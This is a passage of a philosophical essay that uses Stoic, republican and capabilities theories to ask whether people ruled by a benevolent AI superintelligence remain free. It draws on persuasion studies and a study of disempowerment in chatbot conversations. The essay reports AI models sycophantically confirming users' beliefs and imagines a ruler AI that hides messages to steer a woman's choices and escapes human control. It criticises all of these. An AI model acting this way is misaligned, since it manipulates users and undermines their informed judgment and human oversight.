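Persuasion is not an injury in itself, and Epictetus spent his working life persuading people. But it is worrying that in the 2026 experiments, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and people's sense that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how much of what it said was inaccurate. Their power to assent was intact, since they accepted what seemed true to them, but they could not tell which claims deserved assent. Falsehood did not seem to be what persuaded them, which is some comfort. In 2025, when Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to use invented information, it became less accurate but no more persuasive.

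### People who call the machine "Master"

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked at what people do of their own accord, whereas experiments measure what AI can do to people who have agreed to be persuaded. The study analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI, from one week in December 2025. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic, and other copies of Claude rated the conversations, though in a test more than 95 per cent of the ratings were within one level of a human's rating.

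Sharma and colleagues define disempowerment much as Epictetus might have. They say that even a prisoner can be empowered within his situation if he understands it and acts from his own values. A person is "situationally disempowered" to the extent that her beliefs are inaccurate, her value judgments are not really hers, or her actions don't match her values. A Stoic would object to the second criterion, because Sharma and colleagues want each person to discover her own values, while Epictetus thought that most people's values were sincerely held but wrong.

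Severe cases were rare. Conversations that could seriously distort someone's view of reality made up 0.076 per cent of the total, usually because the AI had enthusiastically confirmed what the user already believed. The potential for at least moderate disempowerment was much more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, at about 8 per cent. Some people asked the AI whether to shower or eat first. Others asked it for the exact wording of every message to a romantic partner and sent what it wrote. A few regretted sending the messages and said "it wasn't me".

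Some users called the AI "Master", asked its permission for everyday decisions and told it that it knew best. Epictetus's test for slavery was whether someone says "Master" sincerely and with feeling. Some of these users were role-playing, and others made the AI call them "Master" instead, so the word alone is weak evidence. But those who meant it would count as slaves by his test, though nobody owned or threatened them.

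In feedback that users chose to submit, conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment also received approval more often than the average conversation. This weakens the hope that consumers will keep AI safe by choosing what is good for them. The share of such conversations in the feedback rose between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues could not say why, and the mix of people giving feedback may have changed.

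### From chatbots to a ruler

These findings are only indirect evidence about a superintelligence. In the 2025 experiments, a model trained with ten times as much computing power was only about 1.6 points more persuasive, and there may be a limit to how far conversation can move anyone. So the results do not show that a vastly more intelligent machine could make people believe anything. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) adds that most such research has dealt with public policy, has drawn its participants from Britain and the United States, and has not recorded how often models use manipulative tactics.

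But the experiments also leave out most of what would make a ruler dangerous. Participants talked to a stranger for about fifteen minutes and then went back to newspapers, friends and other sources the AI did not control. A superintelligence that governed people might be their teacher, doctor and newspaper from childhood. Nobody has tested that, and nobody could do so ethically. The closest evidence is about people who controlled what others saw and heard, such as the slaveholders who gave Douglass's companions a week of whisky to put them off freedom.

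The Stoics had a story about a ruler who manipulates appearances. According to Diogenes Laertius, the Stoic Sphaerus was at the court of King Ptolemy in Egypt and maintained that a wise person never holds a mere opinion. The king had wax pomegranates put in front of him. When Sphaerus was fooled, the king shouted that he had assented to a false impression. Sphaerus answered that he had accepted only that it was reasonable to think they were pomegranates, not that they were.

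Sphaerus's clever answer suggests a useful habit. A person who treated everything a superintelligence told her as merely reasonable to believe would avoid a good deal of false certainty, but she would still act on falsehoods that seemed reasonable, as Sphaerus did when he reached for the wax fruit. If the king had also supplied the table, the guests and every book about pomegranates, Sphaerus would have had no way to discover the trick, and his caution would not have helped him live in the real world.

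### Why the machine is not Zeus

Luck's comparison with God raises a question for the Stoics in particular, who were delighted to live under Zeus. They thought they could follow him without servility because he was wholly good, shared his reason with them, could not override their wills and had made an order they could understand. A manufactured ruler compares poorly with Zeus on most of these points.

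A superintelligence's goodness would depend on the people who designed and trained it, and they could make mistakes. Even if they made none and it was completely benevolent, it would probably show its benevolence by giving people health, money and safety, which the Stoics called indifferent. Plutarch's complaint that Zeus never gives people virtue would apply to the machine too.

It might do better on shared reason. We and the machine could recognise the same good argument without either being part of the other, but recognising an argument requires following it. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (Gamburd, 2026) discusses the proof about the equations of fluid flow that some ten thousand AI agents produced in 88 hours in September 2026. A computer had checked it in 616,000 lines of code, but as far as Gamburd knew when writing, no human had read all 166 pages. Mathematicians have excellent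 reason to accept the result, but someone who accepts it only because a computer checked it has not seen why it is true. Gamburd expects later proofs that nobody could follow in a lifetime. If a ruler's decisions were like that, people might have good grounds to trust them without exercising the judgment that, for Epictetus, made them the equals of the gods.

The Stoic argument fails most clearly on the will. Epictetus believed that Zeus had put human judgment beyond even his own reach, but nobody has put it beyond a machine's. A machine could lie to a person, choose which facts she came across, or alter her brain with drugs, and a benevolent one would refrain only because it thought it should.

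Another difference, unrelated to those four conditions, is that Zeus wills everything that happens, so a Stoic achieves nothing by resisting him. But a superintelligence would exist because particular people had decided to build it. Until they had built it, accepting it as fate would make no more sense than accepting a burglary someone was still planning. In these respects a superintelligence is much more like Caesar than Zeus, so a Stoic can be glad that Zeus exists and still oppose the superintelligence.

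### One comfortable life

Suppose a woman called Marta has epilepsy and lives under a ruler of this kind. It pays her a good income, supplies the pills that prevent her seizures and advises her on anything she asks about. It has never lied to her or refused her anything important. When she thinks about moving to the coast to live near her brother, the ruler tells her, truthfully, that the hospital there is poor and that she and her brother quarrel after three days together. She decides to stay.

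Epictetus would need to know how Marta made the decision before he could say whether she is free. If she weighed the reasons herself, and would keep her integrity even if the ruler threatened to stop her pills, she is free in his sense. If she would betray a neighbour to keep them, the ruler is her master even if it never asks her to. If she no longer weighs anything and only asks what she should want, she has become like the tame lion. He would give the ruler modest credit for the pills, which are good to have if one can get them.

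Pettit would call Marta unfree in all three cases, because her income and medicine depend on a will that nobody can check. *Digital Domination* (2025) describes a slave who behaves as his master wants because he expects the master to step in otherwise, so the master controls him without interfering. Marta might similarly drop a plan, without receiving any orders, because she guessed the ruler would dislike it. To free her, a republican would give her a legal right to the income and pills, a court that could enforce that right against the ruler, and somewhere else to go. Sparrow prefers not to build a superintelligence, because he thinks no court could enforce anything against it.

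Some of Pettit's critics would reach the same verdict by different reasoning. One critic whom Pettit answers defines the ideal as having "no other individual as master", so it matters whether the machine is an individual. If it is only an elaborate tool, Marta's masters are the people who control it.

Nussbaum's judgment also has to be inferred from her view that people's worth is secure but that they need support and opportunity to use their abilities. She would value the medicine far more than Epictetus does, since frequent seizures would prevent Marta from doing much that she cares about. She would also value the money. But the abilities she considers central include planning one's own life and taking part in political decisions, and Marta has no say in how the ruler governs. Nussbaum could therefore say that Marta is better off than many people in poor democracies but still lacks something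 she is entitled to. This seems the most accurate of the three verdicts, because it treats both the medicine and the lack of a vote as important.

Now suppose the ruler had foreseen all this and wanted to spare Marta the disappointment. For years it showed her fewer of her brother's messages and more news about storms on the coast. Everything she saw was true, and she never thought of moving.

Pettit and Nussbaum can both explain what is wrong with this. The ruler has interfered with Marta's choice by hiding part of it, and has planned her life for her. The Stoic has more trouble, because nobody made her accept anything that seemed false to her. He can call the ruler unjust because it managed a rational being as a boy with a stick manages cattle. To say that it harmed her, he would have to add that she now judges her own situation less well than she would have, and that good judgment is the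 one thing she must not lose. That is convincing, but it means that another mind has damaged her will without threatening her, which Epictetus thought impossible.

### Comfort from the builders

The people who build such a ruler might want to reassure those it governs. They could truthfully tell Marta that the machine's intelligence does not reduce her worth and that she can still live well. But they would be in the same position as a slave-owner who consoles his slave, because they chose to create her situation, even though it is an external for her.

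If the machine escapes human control, its builders will differ from a slave-owner because it will rule them too, and they will be able to speak to Marta partly as fellow subjects. They might also be unable to undo what they have done, whereas an owner can free his slave whenever he likes. In that case they could decently offer her consolation along with an apology. Before they have built it, they have no such excuse, because they can still stop.

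Their motives would also deserve scrutiny. Sparrow suspects that writers on friendly AI pay so little attention to unequal power partly because powerful organizations fund their work. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that the companies supplying persuasive AI could gain influence by deciding which positions it will argue for. The claim that people under a kind machine have lost nothing important would suit those companies very well.

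Marta would most likely hear this from the machine, which would be patient and well informed and could quote Epictetus to her. It might be right. But if it is as persuasive as its builders hope, she would probably agree whether or not it was right, so her agreement could not reassure her or anyone else that the claim was true.
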